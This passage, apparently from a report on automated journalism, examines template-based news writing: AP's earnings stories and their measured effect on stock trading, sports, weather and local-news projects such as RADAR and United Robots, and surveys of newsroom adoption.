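Blankespoor suggested two reasons why old news would have this effect. The stories may bring a company to the attention of casual investors who had never heard of it. They may also make owning the shares less work, because the owner knows a short summary will appear every quarter. The paper didn't test either idea directly.

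### Eleven per cent or 38?

Nieman Lab in December 2016 and IR Magazine in January 2017 reported a much larger increase in trading, about 38%. They were describing an early version of the study, which Blankespoor, deHaan and Zhu circulated as *Robo-journalism and Capital Markets*. The figure was 11% by February 2017, when Simmons wrote about it, and remained 11% in the published version, although the sample had shrunk from 2,433 companies to 2,268.

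None of these accounts explains why the number fell. Nieman Lab quoted the researchers as finding that the effect kept growing for several quarters after a company's first automated story, so an estimate for companies that had been getting stories for a year would be higher than an average over all quarters. That might explain the drop, but this is a guess, and a change in the statistical model could also have caused it. The lower figure is the better one to use because it went through review at an academic journal.

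IR Magazine also wrote that 57% of the companies AP now covered had previously had no coverage. Nieman Lab made the narrower and more plausible claim that 57% had previously had no coverage from AP. AP had covered the other 43% at least occasionally, so the rise from 300 stories to 4,000 came partly from covering those companies every quarter.

### How far the result reaches

This is better evidence than most on automated news because it rests on records of stock trades, not on what vendors or editors remember. It is still limited because AP chose the order of the rollout, mostly by company size, so the companies that got stories early were larger than those that got them late or never. The method allows for that difference as long as trading in the groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The researchers found that trends before automation were similar in every group except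 the 23 companies added late, and dropping those did not change the results.

They also left out 210 companies that AP had written up by hand every quarter before automation. These companies had a median market value of $26.5 billion, and there was no comparable group to measure them against. The study therefore does not show how automation affected a company like Apple. An automated AP paragraph probably made little difference there, given how much else investors can read about Apple, but this is an inference.

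AP collaborated with the researchers, gave them what they called extensive support, and part-owned Automated Insights during the period they studied, so it had some interest in favorable findings about the product. There is no particular reason to doubt the main result, because the researchers' universities paid for the work and AP had no control over the trading data. But some details, such as how often AP's editors pulled an automated story because of a bankruptcy or other upheaval, depend on AP's own account.

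It is also unclear how many people saw the stories. Yahoo Finance, CNBC and others republished them, but many sites delete AP's automated articles after a few weeks or months, and news archives leave most of them out, so the researchers could establish only a lower limit on republication.

DeHaan pointed out that higher trading volume could be bad if inexperienced investors were overreacting to thin news. The evidence on depth and volatility suggests that they weren't, at least not enough to unsettle prices. Nobody measured whether the people who traded made money. Some companies may not have welcomed the extra trading, as deHaan told IR Magazine: "Maybe they want a quieter life."

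The study also measured a benefit that AP had not been aiming for. AP wanted to tell people about local employers, and its business editor, Lisa Gibbs, told Nieman Reports that her readers were more likely to shop at Walmart than to own its shares. Trading data can't show how the automated stories affected readers who owned no shares, such as those who learned that the local factory's owner was losing money. The effect on them could be larger or smaller than 11%.

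### News for people who pay for speed

Bloomberg, Reuters and Dow Jones also automated financial news, but their main customers are professionals who trade on it. Dow Jones sends out flashes, which are single headlines without a story. On 22 July 2014 it reported quarterly earnings of $1.84 a share for the manufacturer United Technologies within the same minute as the company did. AP's automated story on Inventure went out at 10:40 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the announcement and too late to be of use to a professional trader. Wordsmith writes a story in seconds, so most of the delay must have come before the writing, probably while people at Zacks were preparing the data.

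At a Columbia University event that Fortune (2016) covered, the journalist James Stewart said of breaking financial news, "Computers find it, and traders trade on it." Reuters had been scanning company announcements by computer since at least 2006. *Bloomberg's Use of Automated Tools for Financial Journalism* (Bruns, 2024) describes a conference paper by Brian So on Bloomberg's automated reporting of the results of companies listed in Hong Kong. Company results suit automation because the reports are full of numbers, follow a set form and have to be accurate.

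In the fastest part of the news business, analytics services classify each item as it arrives and pass the result to trading software. In *First to Read the News*, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa studied one major provider. Different releases of its product classified news events differently, which let them separate the effect of the service from the effect of the news. Coverage by the service made share prices and trading volume respond faster, and it made shares harder to trade immediately after the article.

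AP's stories had nearly the opposite effect. Prices moved no faster, but shares became easier to trade, most likely because of who read the stories. When some traders know something a moment before others, the others have reason to be wary of trading with them. But DeHaan and his colleagues think large investors could attribute the extra trading after AP's stories to ordinary people reading the news, so they did not have to fear that somebody knew more than they did.

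AP, then, gained mainly by covering companies that hardly anyone had been writing about, and gained little from speed. Between 2012 and 2015, *The Wall Street Journal* covered fewer than 1% of American listed companies' earnings announcements, and even Dow Jones's specialist newswire wrote articles on fewer than 18%. Once Zacks had the data and AP had the template, covering each additional company cost very little. A newsroom that uses an LLM to produce faster versions of stories its rivals already have should not expect the same benefit.

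"Hardly anyone" is also more accurate than "nobody". The researchers found no other article about Inventure's October 2014 results in the two news databases they searched, but Just Food had published one.

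## What did automation do for sports, weather, earthquakes and local news?

In sports, weather and local news, some automated writing projects replaced work people had been doing, and others produced stories nobody had been writing. Companies that sold the software often said their stories replaced nobody's work, which was close to the truth for most of AP's earnings reports. In sports, weather and local news, customers' own accounts usually show whether a project replaced work, because they describe what the customers did before they had the software.

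### College games and fantasy leagues

In spring 2010 the Big Ten Network, a joint venture between a conference of large American universities and Fox, began posting recaps of baseball and softball games written by Narrative Science's software. Scorekeepers emailed in the data after each game, and a story could appear within minutes. Bachman quotes Narrative Science's chief executive in *Are Sportswriters Really Necessary?* as saying no person edited the copy. Michael Calderon, the network's head of new media, said sending reporters to every game would be "logistically impossible".

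Universities were already writing up these games, though. Before it had the software, the network relied on their summaries, according to Lohr (2011), in *In Case You Wondered, a Real Human Wrote This Column*. Bachman printed the software's opening for a Michigan–Iowa baseball game next to those from the two universities' sports offices. Michigan's office wrote that its team had salvaged the last game of the series, while Iowa's pointed out that Iowa had won the series despite the loss. The software's version began, "Michigan held off Iowa for a 7-5 win on Saturday." So the software gave the network faster and more neutral copy.

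That autumn the network added updates on football and basketball. In September 2011, within a minute of the end of the third quarter, the software reported that Wisconsin "appears to be in the driver's seat" with a 51–10 lead, though a sportswriter would have called the game over. Calderon told Lohr that the updates brought in readers from Google, which ranked fresh pages on popular subjects highly, and that traffic for football games was 40% higher than in 2009. The 40% is the network's own figure, and it doesn't separate the software's effect from other changes between the two seasons.

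Yahoo used Automated Insights' software to write recaps of weekly match-ups in its fantasy football leagues, in which friends pick imaginary teams of real players and score points from the players' statistics. Each recap interested perhaps a dozen people, and no journalist would have written it. The software had complete data, because a fantasy match consists entirely of statistics. In InformationWeek's *Big Data Learns To Write*, an Automated Insights executive said the software produced thousands of texts a second, which helps explain how vendors could produce far more stories than any newspaper.

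### Minor-league baseball and the Washington Post

AP covered some minor-league baseball, the professional game below the major leagues, until 2006. It resumed coverage in June 2016, using Wordsmith to write stories from data supplied by MLB Advanced Media, the minor leagues' official statistician. The stories covered 142 teams in 13 leagues. AP said it would cover more than 10,000 games a year, according to Poynter (2016), while Wordsmith's vendor, Automated Insights, put the total at nearly 10,000. The vendor's figure is probably the better one, because if each team plays about 140 games, with two teams to a game, the total is just under 10,000. The vendor also wrote that AP had not been covering any of these games, which was true only of the previous decade.

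The Associated Press told its customers' sports editors that AP's baseball editors and reporters had helped configure the software. The finished stories went straight to the wire. They also ran on the websites of the minor leagues and the clubs, so some readers were probably fans who already followed the teams.

A year earlier AP had agreed with the NCAA to automate stories on lower-division college games, which had traditionally gone uncovered. Lou Ferrara, the AP editor behind the earnings project, told Poynter (2015) that software would eventually write game stories for the major leagues too. AP began automating major-league baseball stories in 2018 with software from a different firm, Data Skrive, but the first story was a preview, according to GeekWire. A preview is safer to automate than a game story because it draws on past statistics and can't leave out something important that happened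 in the game.

The *Washington Post* built its own program, Heliograf, and first used it at the Rio Olympics in August 2016. Poynter (2016) reported that four years earlier, the paper's sports staff had compiled medal results from television and written the briefs by hand, and four reporters had done the same for the 2012 election results. In Rio, Heliograf produced around 330 articles and 600 alerts, according to *The Washington Post rolls out automation for the Olympic Games*. Some of them went only to the paper's own reporters.

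For the 2016 election, the *Washington Post*'s Heliograf software produced about 500 stories, which drew more than 500,000 clicks, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post's robot reporter has published 850 articles* (2017). In 2012, *Post* staff had produced only 15% as many, or about 75. Editors could add reporting to an automated election story or overwrite the text, and Heliograf alerted the newsroom when results were trending in an unexpected direction.

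Heliograf also covered high-school football around Washington. Similar coverage by another American publisher's software embarrassed that publisher in 2023. Heliograf produced around 850 articles in its first year. Once it was running, about five people worked on it full time, not counting the editors they borrowed. That is about 170 articles per person in a year, and a reporter writing short results stories could easily write more. The comparison is a little unfair because the team was also improving the software and sending out alerts. Still, Jeremy Gilbert, who ran the project, told Digiday that the *Post* was only starting to work out the economics.

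### Swedish football, with quotes

MittMedia, then Sweden's largest local newspaper group, spent €500,000 on freelancers in 2014, largely because it covered so much lower-division sport. It then found that readers spent little time on match reports, even those about top teams. Fans still expected their local paper to carry them, so MittMedia automated them all. The software came from United Robots, which MittMedia's chief digital officer had co-founded. Everysport supplied the score, half-time score, scorers, league table and any winning or losing streaks.

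These details come from *Reimagining local sports*, a United Robots marketing brochure. Its main source is Henning Johannesson, who was MittMedia's head of sport before he joined United Robots. According to the brochure, there were more than 10,000 automated texts in the first year, and the number of local match reports rose by 25–50%. If software wrote all the reports after the change, between two thirds and four fifths of them replaced reports that people used to write. *Robot journalists revive hyperlocal communities left behind by declining regional media* quotes Cecilia Campbell of United Robots as saying that in most cases the choice is between "a robot text, or no text at all", but the brochure's figures imply that this was true of at most a third of MittMedia's match reports.

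In 2018 United Robots began adding coaches' comments to its match reports, something template-written stories usually lack. After a match, the software texted the coach a question based on the story it was producing, and the reply went into the report. According to the company's chief executive, in *What happens when bots become editors?*, each answer passed through automatic filters and then a check at the newspaper. This is a better solution than the stock quotations in the BBC's high-street story, because the Swedish coaches were at least talking about the match being reported.

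According to United Robots, 602 coaches had supplied 6,272 published comments to its Swedish customers by January 2020, and 28% of the teams were women's. The editor of one small title with no dedicated sports reporters thought the results were comparable to a story that a reporter had done by phone.

MittMedia also credited sport with 30–40% of its digital subscription sales in the first year after the change, and with 10,000 new subscribers. But at the same time it had reorganised its ten sports desks, assigned reporters to the top teams and told them to publish at least one story a day about each. Readers had shown little interest in match reports but a lot in top teams. The reporters' stories therefore seem likelier than the automated ones to have sold the subscriptions, though the software may have given reporters time to write them.

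### Forecasters who kept the weather and gave up the writing

Canada's forecasters still analysed the weather after FoG arrived in the early 1990s. They prepared the forecast as a map on a graphics workstation, and FoG turned it into English and French text. Kittredge and colleagues reported that the forecasters liked the system and thought less about wording. The designers had left out rare sentences that needed deep meteorological reasoning, such as warnings of stronger winds in fjords. Over time they came under pressure to add some, because an unexpected gale in an Arctic fjord matters a great deal to people sailing there.

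By June 2003, a different rule-based system called SCRIBE could produce all the Canadian weather service's marine forecasts, according to Marcoux, Mclean and colleagues in *SCRIBE marine*. The system had already written public forecasts for several years. Forecasters adjusted the predicted winds and waves, and SCRIBE generated the text in English and French.

Researchers at the University of Aberdeen built SumTime, which the company Weathernews used to draft forecasts for North Sea oil rigs. A forecaster corrected the numbers, generated a draft, often corrected the numbers again after reading it, and then edited the text. In the summer of 2003 the developers compared 2,728 drafts with the versions sent to clients. Forecasters had left about 60% of the phrases unchanged. Some hardly touched the drafts, while one changed 93% of the phrases. Much of the editing reflected personal taste. For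 example, three forecasters routinely changed "easing" to "decreasing", but most of their colleagues left it alone.

The developers also asked 73 regular readers of marine forecasts to compare texts, a test Reiter describes in detail in *NLG Evaluation*. Each of five forecasts had three versions: the forecaster's own, SumTime's, and a hybrid that put the forecaster's choice of facts into SumTime's words. Each reader saw two of the three and said which was better.

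| Comparison with the forecaster's text | Preferred the computer's or hybrid text | Preferred the forecaster's | Thought them the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime: more appropriate | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| SumTime: more accurate | 51% | 33% | 15% |
| SumTime: easier to read | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| Hybrid: more appropriate | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Hybrid: more accurate | 45% | 36% | 19% |
| Hybrid: easier to read | 51% | 17% | 33% |

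Reiter relies on only two of these rows, the ones that tested predictions the team had made beforehand. As predicted, readers found SumTime's texts more appropriate and the hybrid texts easier to read. The accuracy result looks just as strong, but Reiter doesn't rely on it because the team hadn't predicted it, and someone who tries enough comparisons will always find one that looks significant.

The hybrid's lead on readability is the most interesting result because the texts differed only in their wording. *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (2005) found that forecasters differ in how they use words and readers differ in how they understand them. Reiter's example is "by late evening", which readers find more ambiguous than "by midnight". Software that always picks the same clear phrase has an advantage here, but less of one in a football report, where readers might tire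 of the repetition. The study is limited because the developers ran it themselves, used five forecasts and didn't randomise the order of the texts.

The website of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, offered forecasts for nearly 5,000 places, but the written part described the wider region because writing one for each place by hand would have taken weeks. Software from Arria produced 15,000 texts, covering three days for every place, in under a minute. Sripada, Burnett and colleagues (2014) report in *A Case Study*, a paper by staff of both organisations, that experts checked the output for nearly two years so that they saw every season. Of 35 people who filled in a questionnaire on the trial site, 34 said the text helped them understand the forecast. This is encouraging, but people who disliked the trial page may not have stayed to fill in the questionnaire.

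### Warnings and earthquakes

Hazard reports have to be fast, and they often lose their value within hours. United Robots supplied the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* with about 350 stories a day on road accidents and weather warnings, according to the company. The stories used data from traffic and weather services and included satellite map images. That rate would produce almost 130,000 stories a year, most of them relevant only to people on a particular road or stretch of coast.

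Quakebot dealt with far fewer events, and it left each draft in the *Los Angeles Times*'s publishing system for someone to approve. Slate reported at the time that Ken Schwencke did this on the morning of the Westwood earthquake, after the shaking woke him. The story was online about three minutes after the earthquake, and reporters replaced or expanded it as they learned more. A person would certainly have written about an earthquake that woke Los Angeles, so Quakebot saved minutes on the larger earthquakes and added stories only about the many small ones. In 2017, a faulty notice led it to report an earthquake from 1925 as news.

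### RADAR and the 30,000 stories

The most ambitious local project was RADAR (Reporters And Data And Robots), in Britain. In July 2017 the Press Association (PA), the national news agency, and a start-up called Urbs Media won €706,000 from a Google fund for news projects to build it. They planned for a handful of journalists to produce up to 30,000 local stories a month from public data. In *Press Association is using artificial intelligence to help local news organisations*, PA's editor-in-chief, Pete Clifton, said that anyone who read a hundred of the stories would notice "a rhythm to them", and that local reporters should treat them as a foundation to build on.

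PA opened the service to every local newsroom in Britain in June 2018, after a pilot with 35 titles (Tobitt, 2018, *Press Association trial of 'robot-written' story service now open*). By January 2019 it had five data reporters and two editors and was producing about 8,000 stories a month, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Boosting local news with data journalism and automation* (2019). Each reporter wrote about two templates a week, roughly half the pace that Diakopoulos reported, and each template yielded around 200 local versions. One template produced a story on how many people died on Shropshire's roads in 2017, along with versions for other areas using their own figures.

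The target of 30,000 was probably never realistic for a team of that size. RADAR divided Britain into 391 local areas and worked on about 40 data projects a month, according to PA Media Group's *RADAR signs its first paying subscribers*. Even if every project had produced a story for every area, the total would have been under 16,000 a month. Many datasets don't have separate figures for that many areas, and a good reporter drops the areas where nothing interesting happened.

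A sports service can use a football template every weekend for years, but much of RADAR's work goes into templates for one release of one dataset. RADAR therefore has to use each of these templates for many places to make the work worthwhile. For each one, a journalist finds the angle, reports the national background and writes both into the template. The software only adds the local figures and the comparisons between them.

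Local papers added less to the stories than Clifton had hoped. RADAR's own audit of October 2018 found that print titles reworked about half the stories and websites about one in five. JPI Media, a large regional publisher, ran 95% with only small changes and a local headline. Its manager told Columbia Journalism Review that the service let it cover subjects it might otherwise not be able to cover. The Midlands News Association used the stories more as Clifton intended. When RADAR's figures showed that a quarter of calls to the health service's helpline ended in a trip to an emergency department, its journalists built a page around pressure on the local health service.

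Google's funding ran out, and in 2019 RADAR began charging an annual fee based on how many areas a customer wanted. Its first paying publishers included JPI, Archant and Iliffe, and 329 print, digital and radio outlets were using its stories at the time, according to WARC. About five years after launch, RADAR said it was producing around 150,000 stories a year, according to the Royal Television Society's *AI*. That is about 12,500 a month, well above the 2019 figure but less than half the original plan. *Automated Journalism in UK Local Newsrooms* (2023) calls RADAR the UK's largest provider of automated local stories, but its source is Urbs Media, which co-owns RADAR.

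The service was still running in November 2025. RADAR's Bluesky feed listed one week's output, which included hospital waiting times, breastfeeding, finds of treasure, road closures and daily food hygiene ratings. Data on several of these topics come out on a regular schedule, which suggests that RADAR now reuses some of its templates.

### House sales

Swedish local papers used to print property sales as lists of buyers, sellers, addresses and prices. United Robots turned each sale into a short story with a headline about whatever was unusual, such as a very high price or a very large house. MittMedia introduced these stories in late 2017 and put them behind its paywall from the start. Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian daily, followed in 2019 with a project led by one journalist without a technical background. Newsrooms could also set alerts for particular names or districts, which pointed reporters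 to sales that might contain a bigger story.

Before automation, MittMedia's sites each carried about two property stories a month, according to Press Gazette's *Hot property* (2021), an article that United Robots sponsored. So the automated stories added new coverage, although the information in them already existed.

The sponsored article's other numbers are uncertain. It reports that stories per site rose to 480 a week, which would be more than 470,000 a year across MittMedia's 19 sites, but also that the software wrote 61,800 in a year, or about 63 a week per site. The lower figure is more plausible, because MittMedia's chief digital officer separately gave a total of 64,000 automated stories in a year. However, he counted a little over 3 million page views, while the sponsored article gave 17.6 million. The two counts may cover different years, or one may include only logged-in readers.

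The company said the property stories had attracted more than 1,000 subscribers in a year, which would be about 2% of the 50,500 digital subscribers MittMedia had at the start of 2018. At €9 a month, a thousand people who stayed for a year would bring in about €108,000, which is useful money for stories that cost almost nothing each. Bergens Tidende attributed 5% of the subscriptions sold through its articles to property stories. Such counts generally attribute a subscription to the article on which the reader decided to pay, but some of those readers would have subscribed sooner or later because of another article.

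### How many readers did a story get?

Dividing page views by stories gives a rough idea of how small the audiences were.

| Automated stories | Number | Page views | Per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post*, 2016 election | 500 | over 500,000 | about 1,000 |
| MittMedia property, one year (Press Gazette) | 61,800 | 17.6 million | about 285 |
| MittMedia, one year (company talk) | 64,000 | over 3 million | about 50 |
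| Bergens Tidende property, one year | 12,000 | 1 million | about 85 |

All of these figures come from the publishers or their supplier, and no outside body audited them. They are still informative because companies have no reason to understate their readership. The averages also hide variation, since a few expensive houses probably drew most of the property readers. No newspaper could pay a reporter to write for 50 or even 285 people at a time, so stories like these exist only if software writes them.

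The two kinds of project therefore had different benefits. Where people had done the work before, as with MittMedia's match reports or the *Post*'s medal briefs, automation saved money or time, and the number of stories grew modestly or from a low base. The Met Office's local forecasts, the house sales and most of RADAR's stories gave small groups of people information they had not had before. A publisher that wanted to cut its freelance bill could therefore claim, with some truth, that automation had added coverage.

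The evidence on which uses lasted is patchier. RADAR and AP's earnings stories were both still running in November 2025, and both are sold to news organisations, which pay whether or not a given story finds many readers. Canadian forecasters were still using rule-based text more than a decade after FoG's debut. By 2021, most of Sweden's local publishers were buying property stories from United Robots, according to the company's sponsored article. It has also supplied sports stories to a local paper in Argentina, but Campbell said in the Reuters Institute's *How a local paper in Argentina uses AI* that a shortage of structured data, an older obstacle, was holding the company back in Latin America.

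Even where the data exist, someone has to keep the feed working. Sripada, Reiter and colleagues (2004) found that the biggest maintenance job for SumTime was adapting to changes in data formats, and that the language rules caused less trouble. A newspaper that bought a template would soon have had no automated stories if it lost the only person who understood the feed.

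## How many newsrooms adopted it, and what held the others back?

Nobody has taken a census of the newsrooms that used template-based writing, and vendors' non-disclosure agreements made one harder. When Andreas Graefe surveyed the field for the Tow Center in 2016, the vendors Narrative Science and AX Semantics cited such agreements when they declined to name their news clients. Academic researchers have mostly studied a few users in depth. *Automated news in practice* (2023), for example, covers 18 organisations in Europe, North America and Australia, which is enough to learn how they work but not how common they are. *Artificial intelligence in news production* (Vogler, Eisenegger and colleagues, 2023) reports that major Swiss outlets had used automated text for several years, mainly for routine reporting, but this doesn't show what smaller Swiss papers did.

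### What the surveys counted

Five surveys come closest to an adoption rate. Fanta's *Putting Europe's Robots on the Map* (2017) surveyed news agencies. The BDZV, the German newspaper publishers' association, asked publishers about automated news in 2017, and *News Automation* (Lindén, Tuulonen and colleagues, 2019) reports the result. In 2019, the BDZV and the consultancy SCHICKLER asked about AI more broadly for *Trends der Zeitungsbranche 2019*. JournalismAI's *New powers new responsibilities* reports an international survey from the same year. The Reuters Institute's *News automation in UK newsrooms* (2025) reports how British journalists answered a question about automated text in 2023.

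| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDZV, 2017 | German newspaper publishers | Automated news | 7% had experimented, 20% planned to |
| Fanta, 2017 | 15 news agencies, 14 of them European | Automated text | 9 used it, 2 were developing it, 1 had stopped, 3 had none |
| BDZV/SCHICKLER, January 2019 | 72 German publishers and managing directors | Any AI in the newsroom | 19% used it, 64% expected to by 2022 |
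| JournalismAI, 2019 | 71 news organisations in 32 countries | Any AI | Not a measure of automated text |
| Reuters Institute, 2023 | UK journalists | Software that turns data into news texts | 7% knew of it in their newsroom |

News agencies look like the keenest adopters. Of the 23 that Fanta approached, 15 replied, and nine of those were counted as adopters. One of the nine, the Dutch agency ANP, used its program to rewrite journalists' stories in simpler language for children, so eight used templates. Because the other eight agencies Fanta approached never replied, the share of all 23 using templates could have been anywhere from 35% to 70%.

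Even the agencies that replied didn't always know whether their staff used automation. Spain's Efe told Fanta it used none, but journalists in its Washington bureau were using a program that produced simple stories from monthly US unemployment and oil figures. Jairo Mejia, a former correspondent, had written it on his own initiative.

The German figure of 19% is best read as an upper limit. The survey gave robot journalism about sport, weather and the stock market as its example of newsroom AI, but a publisher could also have said yes because it used some other tool. Large publishers were also more likely to take part. According to BDZV's *Verlage öffnen sich immer stärker für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), the participants represented 29% of publishing houses but 57% of newspaper circulation. If none of the other publishers used AI in the newsroom, the rate among all publishers would have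 been between 5% and 6%.

The British figure is the best one for text generation because the question described the technique as one in which "computer software automatically converts data into news texts". The share was 33% among journalists at news agencies, 9% at privately owned media and 3% at publicly owned ones. But it counts journalists, not newsrooms, and only those who knew about the software. A reporter whose paper printed stories from RADAR, the British service described above, could honestly have said no, since the software ran at RADAR and the copy arrived like any other agency story. Later surveys are hard to compare with this one because they cover AI in general, as the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* did with 1,004 journalists in 2024.

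No sound adoption rate exists, but the surveys allow a rough estimate. Before ChatGPT, between 5% and 20% of newspaper publishers in countries like Germany and Britain were probably producing automated stories themselves, along with about half of the larger Western news agencies. The share of publishers was almost certainly higher in Sweden, because so many local publishers there bought from United Robots. Everywhere, many more outlets published automated stories than produced them, because one agency can supply hundreds of outlets. In 2019, 329 outlets used stories from RADAR.

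### A billion texts, very few of them news

Automated Insights' totals make the practice look much more common. The company counted 300 million texts in 2013, a billion in 2014 and more than 1.5 billion in 2016. Carahsoft, a reseller, says the customers behind the annual 1.5 billion came from more than 50 industries.

News was a tiny part of Automated Insights' 1.5 billion texts. AP's earnings and minor-league baseball stories together came to about 26,000 a year, or roughly one text in 58,000. Yahoo's fantasy football leagues accounted for far more. Automated Insights gives over 100 million player recaps on one page and over 70 million draft reports and match recaps a season on another. Even 100 million is only about 7% of the total, so most of the rest was probably business text. The company's featured clients include the chip maker NVIDIA, which used the software for internal reports,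 and the Orlando Magic basketball team, which used it for personalised messages to fans.

For comparison, Reuters, one of the heaviest users in journalism, said in early 2017 that it was publishing about 400 stories a day without human review, along with 950 one-line alerts. That comes to about 146,000 stories a year, or one for every 10,000 texts from Automated Insights.

The number of automated stories can be misleading even when every one is news. In April 2017, Valtteri, a program built by a Finnish research team, produced more than two million stories about Finland's municipal elections. Readers could request a story for any combination of area, party and candidate in three languages, so the total depended mainly on the number of possible combinations.

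### Data, money and people

Many newsrooms lacked the data the software needed. At least four of the nine users in Fanta's study depended on outside suppliers for their data, and at least two paid for it. Most agencies were reluctant to build their own datasets. MittMedia's match reports required a lot of manual work by its data supplier, Everysport, whose staff phoned team leaders and referees after games because most lower divisions had no common reporting system. Lindén and colleagues call this laborious and tedious, but the only feasible solution. A publisher in a country without a supplier like Everysport would have had to pay for those phone calls itself.

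Newsrooms also had to maintain their data once they had it. Lisa Gibbs of AP told Fanta that someone had to keep updating the company records because firms merge and change their names, and an outdated record could produce a wrong or misleading story. Reg Chua of Reuters said "automation is in fact not that cheap", because somebody has to maintain, track and manage it.

Because each new template took work to write, newsrooms kept to subjects that yielded very large numbers of stories. Gibbs said that a script producing 50 employment stories a month was not worth AP's time, and that AP had yet to find "that next big thing" that would yield thousands. Moving Valtteri to another subject also meant writing new templates, although someone who knew the system could add basic English to it in less than half a working day.

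Mejia's program at Efe fits this argument poorly. It covered a couple of monthly statistics, far below AP's threshold, yet he said it worked flawlessly and saved "precious time". It was presumably worthwhile because he wrote it himself. Fifty stories a month can't justify a project involving managers, developers and a vendor, but they may justify a few days' work by a reporter who can program. Few reporters could program, and Efe's management was not working on any automation projects.

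Most newsrooms therefore had to buy the software, as Bartleman and colleagues note. In 2015 a custom system from Automated Insights cost between $10,000 and $50,000 a month, according to Poynter (2015). At the lowest price, a year would have cost $120,000, about what a thousand subscribers paying MittMedia's €9 a month would bring in. MittMedia may have paid much less, because it bought from United Robots, which it partly owned. Still, the comparison suggests why a smaller publisher might have hesitated, because the revenue from a successful product could have been only enough to cover the software.

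Some publishers ran out of money for experiments. Paul Maidment, who edited Forbes.com from 2001 to 2010, told Fanta that the site had tried automated journalism but found it "very clunky", and that after the 2008 financial crisis there was no money to develop it. Forbes.com introduced automated stories only after he left.

Buying a system off the shelf also meant depending on its provider. Lindén and colleagues warn of this risk, and Narrative Science's customers later faced it. Small publishers were in the weakest position. In the 2019 German survey, 96% of publishers with a circulation above 100,000 rated at least one use of AI as relevant or very relevant to them, compared with 58% of smaller ones. BDZV/SCHICKLER note that the smaller publishers had fewer resources and less data.

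### What local papers did with RADAR's stories

RADAR's subscribers avoided most of these obstacles because they received finished copy. For *Automated Journalism in UK Local Newsrooms*, Sina Thäsler-Kordonouri of LMU Munich and Kurt Barling of Middlesex University in London interviewed 11 people by video between September 2021 and March 2022 about how newsrooms used it. They spoke to four journalists and five editors at the publishers Newsquest, JPI Media, MNA Media and Social Spider, and to two RADAR employees. The researchers chose people who used the stories regularly, and wrote that finding them took substantial research because the practice was still far from commonplace. That seems inconsistent with the figure of 329 outlets, unless many outlets left the service to one or two people. One journalist described being the only person in the newsroom who used it.

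Papers varied widely in how much they changed the stories. An editor responsible for several titles said many of them ran the copy "untouched". Another editor put everything on the website and kept the best for the next day's paper. But interviewees said that in most cases they reworked a story before publishing it, by cutting figures, explaining terms, and adding quotes from local officials or an interview with someone the statistics described. One editor treated the service as "a source of stories rather than stories in their own right". Eleven interviews are too few to establish how often each of these happened, but the pattern fits RADAR's own 2018 audit of print titles.

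The complaints followed from the templates' design. A template that has to suit a couple of hundred places can sound generic in any one of them, and interviewees wanted more local detail. They also thought the stories had too many numbers and too few people. One editor called the writing "a bit dry", and a journalist said the articles "have no narrative". Coverage was also uneven, because England publishes far more local data than the rest of the UK.

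The benefits were mostly practical. One journalist said that collecting the same figures through freedom of information requests could take up to a month. Some reporters became more confident with data, in newsrooms where editors said few had been comfortable with numbers. Hardly anyone looked into how the software worked. Staff trusted RADAR because of its link with the Press Association, and one editor was much warier of vendors from outside journalism who described their services vaguely.

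When asked directly, most interviewees said automation had little effect on their work, and one estimated that more than 90% of it didn't rely on a service like RADAR. Thäsler-Kordonouri and Barling concluded that the effect was greater than their interviewees were willing to acknowledge, because the same people described publishing far more data stories on a wider range of subjects. Both accounts can be true, since a service can greatly increase the number of data stories a paper publishes while affecting less than a tenth of its reporters' work.

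All nine newsroom interviewees were customers, which is the study's main limitation for explaining adoption. Editors who had turned RADAR down might have given different reasons, or just said it cost too much.

### What became of the two American pioneers

The two firms that did most to make automated news famous both moved towards other customers. Narrative Science developed Quill, which wrote explanations of company data for business users. Its investors included the insurer USAA and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm. The software company Salesforce agreed to buy Narrative Science in November 2021, completed the purchase on 17 December and made the firm part of Tableau, its data visualisation business. Salesforce said it would no longer sell Narrative Science's products separately, so any newsroom still relying on Quill would have needed a replacement.

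The private equity firm Vista Equity Partners bought Automated Insights in February 2015. That October, Automated Insights launched a self-service version of Wordsmith, in which customers uploaded their own data and wrote their own templates. The company had not set a price, but its founder, Robbie Allen, said the self-service version would cost "significantly less" than having his staff do the work. He hoped to attract customers from many industries.

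Wordsmith appears to have survived. The strongest evidence is that earnings stories on AP's wire still credited Automated Insights in November 2025. The software was evidently running for its best-known news customer then, but it is unclear whether the company was still winning new ones. Automated Insights also has a page offering Wordsmith as a self-service platform, and TrustRadius' *Wordsmith by Automated Insights*, a listing on a software review site, describes the firm as part of Stats Perform, a sports data company. These pages are weaker evidence because old web pages can stay online after a product is discontinued.

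Neither firm's history proves that news was a bad market, since selling to corporations may have been more profitable. But a company that had found hundreds of newsrooms willing to pay $10,000 a month would have had less reason to look for other customers.

### Was it the demand or the technique?

By 2019 adoption had stalled. Lindén and colleagues described progress as slow and AP as one of a few isolated successes, and Graefe told them that little had changed in five years. Adoption may have stalled because few people wanted template-written stories, or because templates could not write the stories people did want.

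Many publishers used automated stories when someone else did the work and the copy was cheap. RADAR's customers kept taking its copy after it began charging, and Swedish publishers bought thousands of reports on football matches and house sales. Filling space was a large part of the reason. One British editor said that how the paper chose RADAR stories depended partly on "how desperate we are for stories" that week. Another said the stories helped in "maintaining content volume" but would not draw a "huge audience", and a journalist said that "data doesn't really sell papers". Page views per story were also low in Sweden and Norway, which suggests that readers had little demand for any single story.

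Seven of Fanta's nine agencies automated finance, sport or both, where the data already existed. Only Reuters and Norway's NTB told him that their software could compare new figures with historical ones and interpret the result. AP had avoided such comparisons because, Gibbs said, more sophisticated stories meant more chances for error. The price of the software was probably not the main obstacle, since there is little sign that Wordsmith's cheaper version brought in many newsrooms after 2015, and newsrooms still had to find the data and write the rules.

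But the technique was not new. Neil Thurman, a journalism researcher at LMU Munich, told Fanta that it had been feasible in the 1990s and called it "a glorified mail merge". FoG was already writing Canada's marine forecasts in that decade. The technology alone can't explain why newspapers waited until the 2010s, or why so many never started. Fanta blamed managers who considered automation only on a large scale and didn't give reporters the tools to do it themselves. The experience of Efe's Washington bureau supports his explanation, but it is a single example, and Mejia, who vouched for the program, had left to found his own start-up.

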